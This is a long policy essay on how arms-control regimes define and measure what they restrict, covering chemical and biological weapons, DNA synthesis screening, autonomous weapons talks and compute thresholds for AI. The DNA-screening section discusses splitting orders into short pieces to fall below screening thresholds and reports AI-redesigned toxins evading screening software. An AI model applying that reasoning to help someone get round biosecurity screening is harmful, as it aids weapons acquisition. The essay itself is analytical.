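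The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, starts by defining what it bans by purpose, much as the biological treaty does. It adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with quantities attached.

| Material | Quantity | What the quantity means |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of this much |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of this much |
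| Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin | 1 tonne | The most a country may hold, for permitted purposes |
| Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2), used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne a year | A government must declare any plant that exceeds it |
| Phosgene (Schedule 3), used in plastics and once as a weapon | 30 tonnes a year | A government must declare any plant that exceeds it |
| Anthrax bacteria | None | |

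The schedules do not cover every chemical used as a weapon. They omit chlorine because industry uses so much of it, though investigators found that Syrian forces had dropped it on towns. Members added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, after an attack with one in Britain. The test of purpose already made it illegal to use either as a weapon, and the schedules mainly determine where inspectors look.

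A similar limit for bacteria would fail because bacteria multiply. Suppose a treaty let each laboratory keep one gram of a species that can double every half hour. Ten doublings, which take five hours, would turn the gram into about a kilogram:

1 g × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 g

If the limit were a milligram, the laboratory would need twenty doublings, or ten hours. Making the limit a thousand times stricter would add only five hours. In practice growth slows as the food runs out, and turning a culture into a weapon is much harder than growing it. But the quantity in the freezer is still almost no guide to how much a country could have next week. By contrast, a country that wants more plutonium needs a reactor to make it and a plant to extract it.

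### The programme that inspectors never saw

The Soviet Union, along with the United States and Britain, held the treaty's official documents. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that defectors exposed the programme after it had gone undetected under the treaty.

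Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of violating the ban. In April 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and the team concluded in 1994 that the spores had escaped from it. Seismic waves can reveal a nuclear test, but there is no comparable signal from a fermenter. The evidence at Sverdlovsk came from an accident, and it took fifteen years to establish what had happened.

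Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several Soviet sites in 1991 and saw equipment they thought made sense only for weapons, but their hosts insisted the work was defensive. Soviet experts then toured American sites. One of them, Ken Alibek, later defected and said he had found no weapons programme, but that his superiors had wanted a report that there was one. Without an agreed test, each government could describe the visits as it liked. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty.

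A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the council rejected the request for an investigation.

### Ten years of work on inspections

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, sampling and continuous monitoring of plants. They reported in 1993 that no single measure was enough but that some combinations could make it easier to tell whether a country was complying. Members then negotiated a binding addition to the treaty, called the protocol, from 1995 to 2001.

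The final draft, about 200 pages long, would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random, asked for clarification where a declaration looked wrong and investigated serious accusations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that amendments could not repair it.

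The Americans argued that the protocol would create false confidence. A country could keep its weapons work out of declared sites, or clean a fermenter before the inspectors arrived, and then cite a favourable report as proof of innocence. Supporters replied that inspections could deter cheating by making it riskier, even if they did not catch every violation. If each visit had a 10% chance of exposing a weapons programme, ten visits would have a 65% chance. But this assumes that the visits are independent, and a country that had fooled one team could fool the next in the same way.

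The US government also feared that inspections would expose commercial secrets. A drug company may spend years developing a high-yielding strain, and an inspector who left with a few cells on a swab could grow it. Wasil and colleagues single out this concern in explaining the rejection. Supporters answered that the draft let a host cover equipment, restrict sampling and decide how to show visitors what they needed, and that several countries had held practice visits without losing secrets. The American drug industry still opposed routine visits, whereas the chemical industry had helped shape the chemical weapons treaty and lobbied for it.

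The third American objection was that declarations would show enemies what the country's biodefence programme could not yet protect against. The concern was reasonable, but secrecy made the programme look worse. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed Project Bacchus and two other secret projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. A visiting team could hardly have told such work from a weapons programme without knowing its purpose.

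The protocol also faced obstacles besides American opposition. Iran and several other countries wanted it to loosen export controls on biological equipment, and Western countries refused. Some allies that criticised the American decision also thought the talks had weakened the draft, partly because American negotiators had insisted on fewer and less intrusive visits.

The protocol failed despite public alarm about biological weapons. The anthrax letters arrived two months after the rejection, and germ weapons dominated American news for several weeks. That December, the Bush administration asked the other members to end the negotiating mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up without agreement. The attacks did lead to a large increase in American spending on biodefence, the kind of work that is hardest to tell apart from a weapons programme.

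### The latest talks

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, but progress has been slow. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that in December 2025, Russian procedural objections reduced that year's formal meeting of members to a single day without substantive debate. The United States used the occasion to promote President Trump's proposal to use AI in verification, but left many aspects of it unresolved.

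The working group made more progress at its August 2026 session. By the end, members had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the words in their report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The remaining 6.5% includes some of the hardest disputes. Even the agreed paragraphs bind nobody until members accept the whole report, and any member can block it. The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

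The members have so far agreed mainly to continue discussing verification. They expect the next review conference, in 2027, to create another working group on it. In February the United States wanted that group to consider only the treaty's ban on weapons and the duty to destroy existing ones, while many others wanted a wider scope. The August compromise borrowed wording from the 1972 treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, the facilitator explained that one item would cover agents and toxins, "including quantities". Governments would therefore discuss quantities again, but they haven't proposed any. They still disagree about whether the results could be legally binding.

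Members also disagree about trade. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Rabitz argues that when a technology benefits some countries at others' expense, governments can still agree by exchanging concessions on unrelated issues. The working group has tried this by designing one new body for scientific advice and another for technical assistance, with matching rules, but a dispute over one can hold up the other.

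### Defining risky research

Governments also want to restrict some legitimate research, because a scientist who studies how a virus might become more dangerous may have to make it more dangerous. The term "gain of function" is too broad to single out this research, because it covers any experiment that gives an organism a new ability, including the work that engineered bacteria to make insulin. The dispute over such research became public in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

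The United States has changed its definition of high-risk pathogen research several times. In 2014 it paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of work on pathogens "likely" to spread widely and cause serious disease in people, but it did not specify what probability counted as "likely".

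Under the terms of a grant, EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, had to notify the National Institutes of Health (NIH) if an altered bat coronavirus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report the result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported it, and that its team had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which is not the same as measuring infectious virus. The grant had a numerical threshold, but there was no agreed standard for measuring against it. The NIH also said that the experiment fell outside the 2017 definition because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. Critics such as Senator Rand Paul still called it gain-of-function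 research.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries without adequate oversight, and a pause on such work elsewhere until a new policy was ready. His order listed seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resist treatment or infect new species, and covered work that could have "significant societal consequences", but did not define "significant". That July the NIH identified more than 40 projects that might qualify, including tuberculosis studies that supporters said posed no pandemic risk. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline.

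### Counting the letters of DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is buying part of a dangerous pathogen. Here regulators do have something to count, because DNA is a string of chemical letters. In 2010 the US government advised companies to screen orders of 200 letters or more. A 2024 framework for buyers with federal research funding kept that threshold but was due to lower it to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

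The choice of length is a compromise between false alarms and evasion. Ten letters can form only about a million combinations, so any given one would appear by chance about 3,000 times in the three billion letters of human DNA, and flagging it would be pointless. At 50 letters, chance matches are no longer a problem, but a low threshold still causes more false alarms because harmless species share longer stretches with their dangerous relatives. A high threshold lets customers avoid screening by ordering short pieces and joining them. Someone who wanted a 2,000-letter gene would need at least 11 pieces to stay below a 200-letter threshold and at least 41 to stay below a 50-letter one, which is more work but still possible.

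A rule about length is easy to verify, but an order's danger depends on what the molecule does. Length also determines only which orders a company checks, not how well it checks them. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

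### A warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror life, meaning cells built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. If it found enough food that has no handedness, it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

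Nobody can make a mirror cell yet, and the authors thought it was at least a decade away. They recommended that scientists not create one, and that funders not support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Few members of the public had heard of the idea. One author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Haas expected similar behaviour from an epistemic community, whose members change course when the evidence undermines their beliefs.

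Participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 2025 issued a similar appeal, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. At later meetings in Paris and Manchester, scientists discussed how close researchers should come to making a living mirror cell. Some sceptics think mirror cells are too distant a prospect to justify restrictions now. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image molecules, has warned against halting work on the molecules themselves, which could become drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

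Mirror life is easier to limit than most biology because no mirror cells exist and no industry depends on them. Zero is therefore an obvious limit to agree on. Limiting the steps that lead to a mirror cell is harder. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could produce useful drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium.

### Why the treaty stayed weak

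The biological treaty has no inspections. Governments may have failed to agree on them because they had nothing reliable to count, or they may not have wanted inspectors and used the difficulty as an excuse.

The treaty's origins favour the second explanation. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because his advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspectors on its territory and was about to expand its programme. Neither government needed a better measure of compliance to reach the agreement it wanted in 1972, and a better one would probably not have made the Soviet Union accept inspections.

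The US rejection of the protocol in 2001 is harder to explain this way, because the United States had accepted intrusive chemical inspections only four years earlier. The chemical treaty shows that a test of purpose is compatible with inspections, but companies could also learn from its schedules which plants inspectors would visit and what they would look for. A biotechnology company facing the protocol could be less sure of either, so the lack of an agreed measure probably strengthened the opposition. It also made the American complaint about false confidence more convincing than it would have been for a chemical plant. The inspectors in Iraq managed without a universal limit, but they had powers that no government would accept voluntarily.

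Governments could have adopted numerical limits during the protocol talks, when Russia pressed for definitions and threshold quantities for particular agents. Western negotiators objected that a country could then present any stock below the threshold as legal, which would undermine the test of purpose. Russia was among the strongest supporters of a numerical limit and had a great deal to hide, since it had inherited the Soviet programme and has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

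## Autonomous weapons: public concern without an agreed definition

The members of the biological weapons treaty agree on what they have banned, even if they cannot tell who is complying. Governments discussing autonomous weapons have spent more than a decade on the earlier step of defining the term. Roughly, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. Governments accepted a working description in September 2026, but they have no treaty on these weapons.

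### Why autonomy is hard to measure

Using a weapon involves searching for targets, selecting one and attacking it, and a machine can do any of these tasks while people do the rest. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on ships since 1980, can do all three to shoot down incoming missiles, which may be only seconds away. The crew can also set it to wait for their approval before it fires. The gun and radar are the same in both modes, so nobody can tell how autonomously a Phalanx is operating without knowing its setting.

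Adding up a weapon's autonomous functions would not produce a useful score. A drone that flies 500 kilometres by itself but fires only on command has a lot of autonomy in navigation. A stationary sentry gun that shoots at anyone who approaches has no autonomy in navigation, yet it is the one that worries people. A weapon's autonomy can also change quickly, since a software update may allow a drone that now needs permission to fire to do so without it, with no change in the drone's appearance.

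Even after an attack, it may be unclear whether a weapon acted autonomously. In 2021 UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters, and that its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The experts did not establish whether it had killed anyone on its own. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information still often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

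Arms inspectors have solved similar problems when they had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. An army would be reluctant to show inspectors its code, and even if it did, it could install different code after they left.

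### Three definitions and two weapons

The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition. It adds that the weapon reacts to sensor readings that match a general target profile, so its user does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

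China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from its surroundings in ways that people did not expect.

Applying the definitions to Phalanx and Harpy shows the difference. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target and explodes. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it attacks one when it picks up a matching signal.

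| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Red Cross | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| China, 2018 | Not autonomous, because the crew can stop it and it does not learn | Not autonomous, because it does not learn and attacks only radars |

China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. Its definition included only weapons that people could not stop once they were activated, which few commanders would want. The ban would have covered hardly any existing weapons, and would not have covered the Harpy drones that China bought from Israel in the 1990s.

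The United States and the Red Cross classify both weapons the same way but disagree about how to regulate them. The American directive allows autonomous weapons if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and exempts defensive systems such as Phalanx from a special review by senior officials. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others.

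### The talks in Geneva

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members agreed in 2013 to discuss "emerging technologies" in this area, met informally from 2014 to 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. Two years later, Russia, the United States and others prevented the treaty's review conference from opening negotiations on binding rules, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

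Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
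| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The totals changed partly because some delegations missed one of the votes. Which states opposed the resolutions matters more than the totals. In the 2023 committee vote, Russia and India voted against, while China, Israel and Turkey abstained, according to the United Nations. The United States voted in favour that year but against in 2025. The early resolutions also required little. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* explains that the 2023 text requested a report and the 2024 text led to talks in New York. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

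In Geneva, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, revised a "rolling text" between sessions. Delegates could spend much of a week on a single verb. The September 2025 draft described weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long argument over whether to add "identify". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included the word by December. The addition could only narrow the description, because a weapon now had to do three things without an operator instead of two.

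The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The agreed description covers one or more weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the description applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, a Phalanx would apparently count even while its crew approved each shot. The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen and a category within which the machine chooses. An officer who marks a particular column of tanks has chosen the targets, but one who tells a weapon to attack any tank in a valley has left the choice to the weapon.

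A test of capability does not require governments to judge each other's purposes, as the biological weapons ban does. But they still cannot observe the capability from outside.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states agreed on the report only after Russia, the United States and others weakened the text in the final session. It lost its references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable and its decisions explainable. Even so, 76 states said they were ready to negotiate a treaty, up from 42 a year earlier.

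### "Meaningful human control"

In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 proposed a way around the problem of definition: governments should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Supporters think this standard is workable because it concerns what people must do, which changes more slowly than technology. They usually take it to mean that a commander should understand the weapon, be able to foresee its effects, and limit where and for how long it operates.

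The December 2025 draft shows how governments could make this more precise. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A commander can largely foresee what a weapon will do if it may search two square kilometres for ten minutes and attack once, but can foresee much less if it may search a whole province for a week. Governments could measure all of these quantities, but the draft gave no figures for them.

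Critics reply that the phrase is so broad that governments with opposite policies can all accept it. A person may also approve an attack without controlling it in any useful sense. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. American officials have long preferred "judgment" to "control", partly because more control does not always mean less harm. People made every decision in British bombing raids in 1941, yet a review that year found that only a third of the crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them.

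The final report affirmed that human control and judgment are needed to comply with international law, but two governments quickly played down its significance. Turkey said that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia called human control important but said that states should choose its forms and methods, according to a transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By then the word "meaningful" had lost so much ground that one side event listed by UNODA was about its "retreat".

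Some scholars defend the vagueness of "meaningful human control." The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that so many states could support it because nobody had settled what it required. If negotiators insisted on a precise definition at the start, they would have to decide whose weapons to ban, and the owners of those weapons would stay away. A vague phrase lets them all start negotiating, and they may develop a shared understanding as they work through cases. Crootof proposed treating existing humanitarian law as a minimum, so that no one could use the phrase to excuse an attack that was already illegal.

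The Geneva talks partly support this argument. Russia and the United States took part for over a decade, and the group eventually agreed on a description. But its members repeatedly used vague wording to postpone the main dispute. Their mandate, for example, was to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

### The review conference of November 2026

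The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russian objections over procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

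The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

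The consensus rule explains only part of this outcome. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey wanted a political commitment rather than a treaty, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which relays *Guardian* reporting. A majority vote could have started negotiations, but these countries could still have refused to join the resulting treaty. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026) attributes the divisions to geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries, which a better definition would not remove.

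### Opposition without much attention

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released what became the campaign's best-known piece of publicity, *Slaughterbots*. In this short film, swarms of palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with explosives. They showed the film at the Geneva talks, and millions watched it online. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write the American directive, called it misleading because people could defend themselves against small drones with measures as simple as nets. Russell and his colleagues answered that nobody had a reliable defence against a mass attack.

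In surveys for the campaign, the polling firm Ipsos told people that these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In December 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries were opposed and 22% were in favour. Opposition was 74% in South Korea, 60% in China, 59% in Russia and 52% in the United States, while half of Indians were in favour. A survey of 28 countries two years later had almost the same overall result. Opposition had been 56% in January 2017, before *Slaughterbots* was released, but that survey covered only 23 countries, so the film may not have caused any of the rise.

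These answers depend on the circumstances people are considering. In experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops, both of which are arguments that governments make.

The surveys are also poor evidence of how much people think about autonomous weapons, because the interviewer raised the subject. Ipsos regularly asks people what worries them most in another survey, but autonomous weapons are not on its list, which includes crime, inflation and war between countries. It is therefore unclear how many people would name the weapons unprompted, though probably very few would. Majorities in Russia and the United States opposed the weapons in 2018, and both governments have continued to resist a treaty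 without obvious political consequences.

### The landmine precedent

Campaigners often cite landmines as a precedent. In 1996 members of the same Geneva convention failed to agree on a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one elsewhere. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines.

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines could define the weapon they wanted banned. The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which an engineer can check by taking one apart. Such a mine is a crude autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition, but a software update cannot change how it works. Mines also had visible victims. Surgeons and amputees described the injuries, and in January 1997 photographers followed Diana, Princess of Wales, through a minefield in Angola. With an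 autonomous weapon, investigators may be unable to tell whether a machine or a person chose the victim.

Landmines had both advantages, so this case cannot show which mattered more. A ban does not always require victims first. In 1995, members of the Geneva convention banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. But their armed forces could easily do without blinding lasers, and they do not think the same of autonomous drones.

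Neither advantage brought major military powers such as the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan into the landmine treaty. In 2021 diplomats objected to a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that a ban among countries that do not make them would achieve little. The landmine treaty still achieved a good deal without those powers. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Casualties have since risen above 6,000 a year, and Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, have left the treaty.

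### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden of the United States and Xi of China also affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this but added no means of verification. Agreeing was probably easy, since neither wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution with wider wording than the 2024 statement, which some governments found harder to accept. It demanded human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not.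 Command and communications systems include sensors and data links as well as the decision to launch, so a government could support the 2024 statement and still reject the resolution.

Presidents Trump and Xi apparently went further in November 2026, alongside a wider dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Without a text, nobody can check what "involved" means or which decisions the agreement covers. The word describes both an officer who approves every strike and a crew that launches a Harpy without knowing which radar it will hit.

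## Artificial intelligence: the measures proposed so far

Governments that discussed autonomous weapons never found a quantity to count, but those that want to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can count training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union and California already use it in law. But training compute measures an input, as the number of boats does in a cod fishery, and researchers disagree about how closely it corresponds to the danger.

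### Counting the arithmetic

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. The model predicts every next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

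training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024, requires 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP to train. This is below the EU threshold of 10^25. Meta's larger model of that year had 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below California's 10^26.

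Even this calculation needs an agreed rule for counting parameters, because many newer models use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25. The first estimate is correct, and the second would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

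An outsider who doesn't know the size of a model can estimate its training compute from the chips used to train it. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 290 days to reach 10^26.

### What the two laws require

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
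| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has duties | Anyone who offers the model in the EU | The developer, with extra duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
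| Extra duties for large developers | None | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use |

Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use. The EU threshold creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does match them. California counts the compute used for the original training run and any later modifications by the developer, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

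Most proposals for an international treaty would set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in four of them. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because the proposals would require different things above the threshold, but it also shows that nobody knows at what level of compute danger begins. Groups in the experiments on climate thresholds stopped cooperating when the uncertainty was far smaller than this.

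### The case for compute

More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. A regulator can therefore use compute to impose duties before a dangerous model exists, rather than waiting to test the finished model. California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and it must favour definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify.

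Compute also depends on physical objects. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and that a few factories make virtually all of the best ones. In July 2026, a UN body of forty experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), reported that several steps in the supply chain each have a single supplier with at least 80% of the world market. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and the American company Nvidia designs them. The ozone negotiators had a similar advantage, because five firms dominated CFC production.

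### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute by improving model design, training methods and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the research, cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls two- to sixfold a year. Barnett gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. The sixtyfold figure matches an estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which depends partly on subjective weights. That paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, so the two figures are not independent.

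The research organisation Epoch AI tracks these trends. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the improvement is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because developers rarely publish their training compute and the tests soon become too easy to track long trends.

The differences between these estimates matter a great deal after only a few years.

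| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP | Time until a hundredth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.6 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.1 years |

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so more models cross a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first notable model with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

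These two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models has to keep raising it, while one who wants to cover every model above a given level of danger has to keep lowering it, because each year a smaller training run can produce that danger. A government therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before updating it.

The AI Act ties the EU threshold to the most advanced models, which suggests it should rise as models advance. *Article 51* (European Commission) requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The figure was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version of the law.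 The ozone treaty's members also had to vote to change their index values, but the science behind those values moved much more slowly than AI does.

The efficiency gains may help small developers less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many of the measured gains may result from larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, someone with a few chips will benefit much less than a large company. However, the study extrapolated from experiments far smaller than any frontier training run, and better data may explain much of the progress instead.

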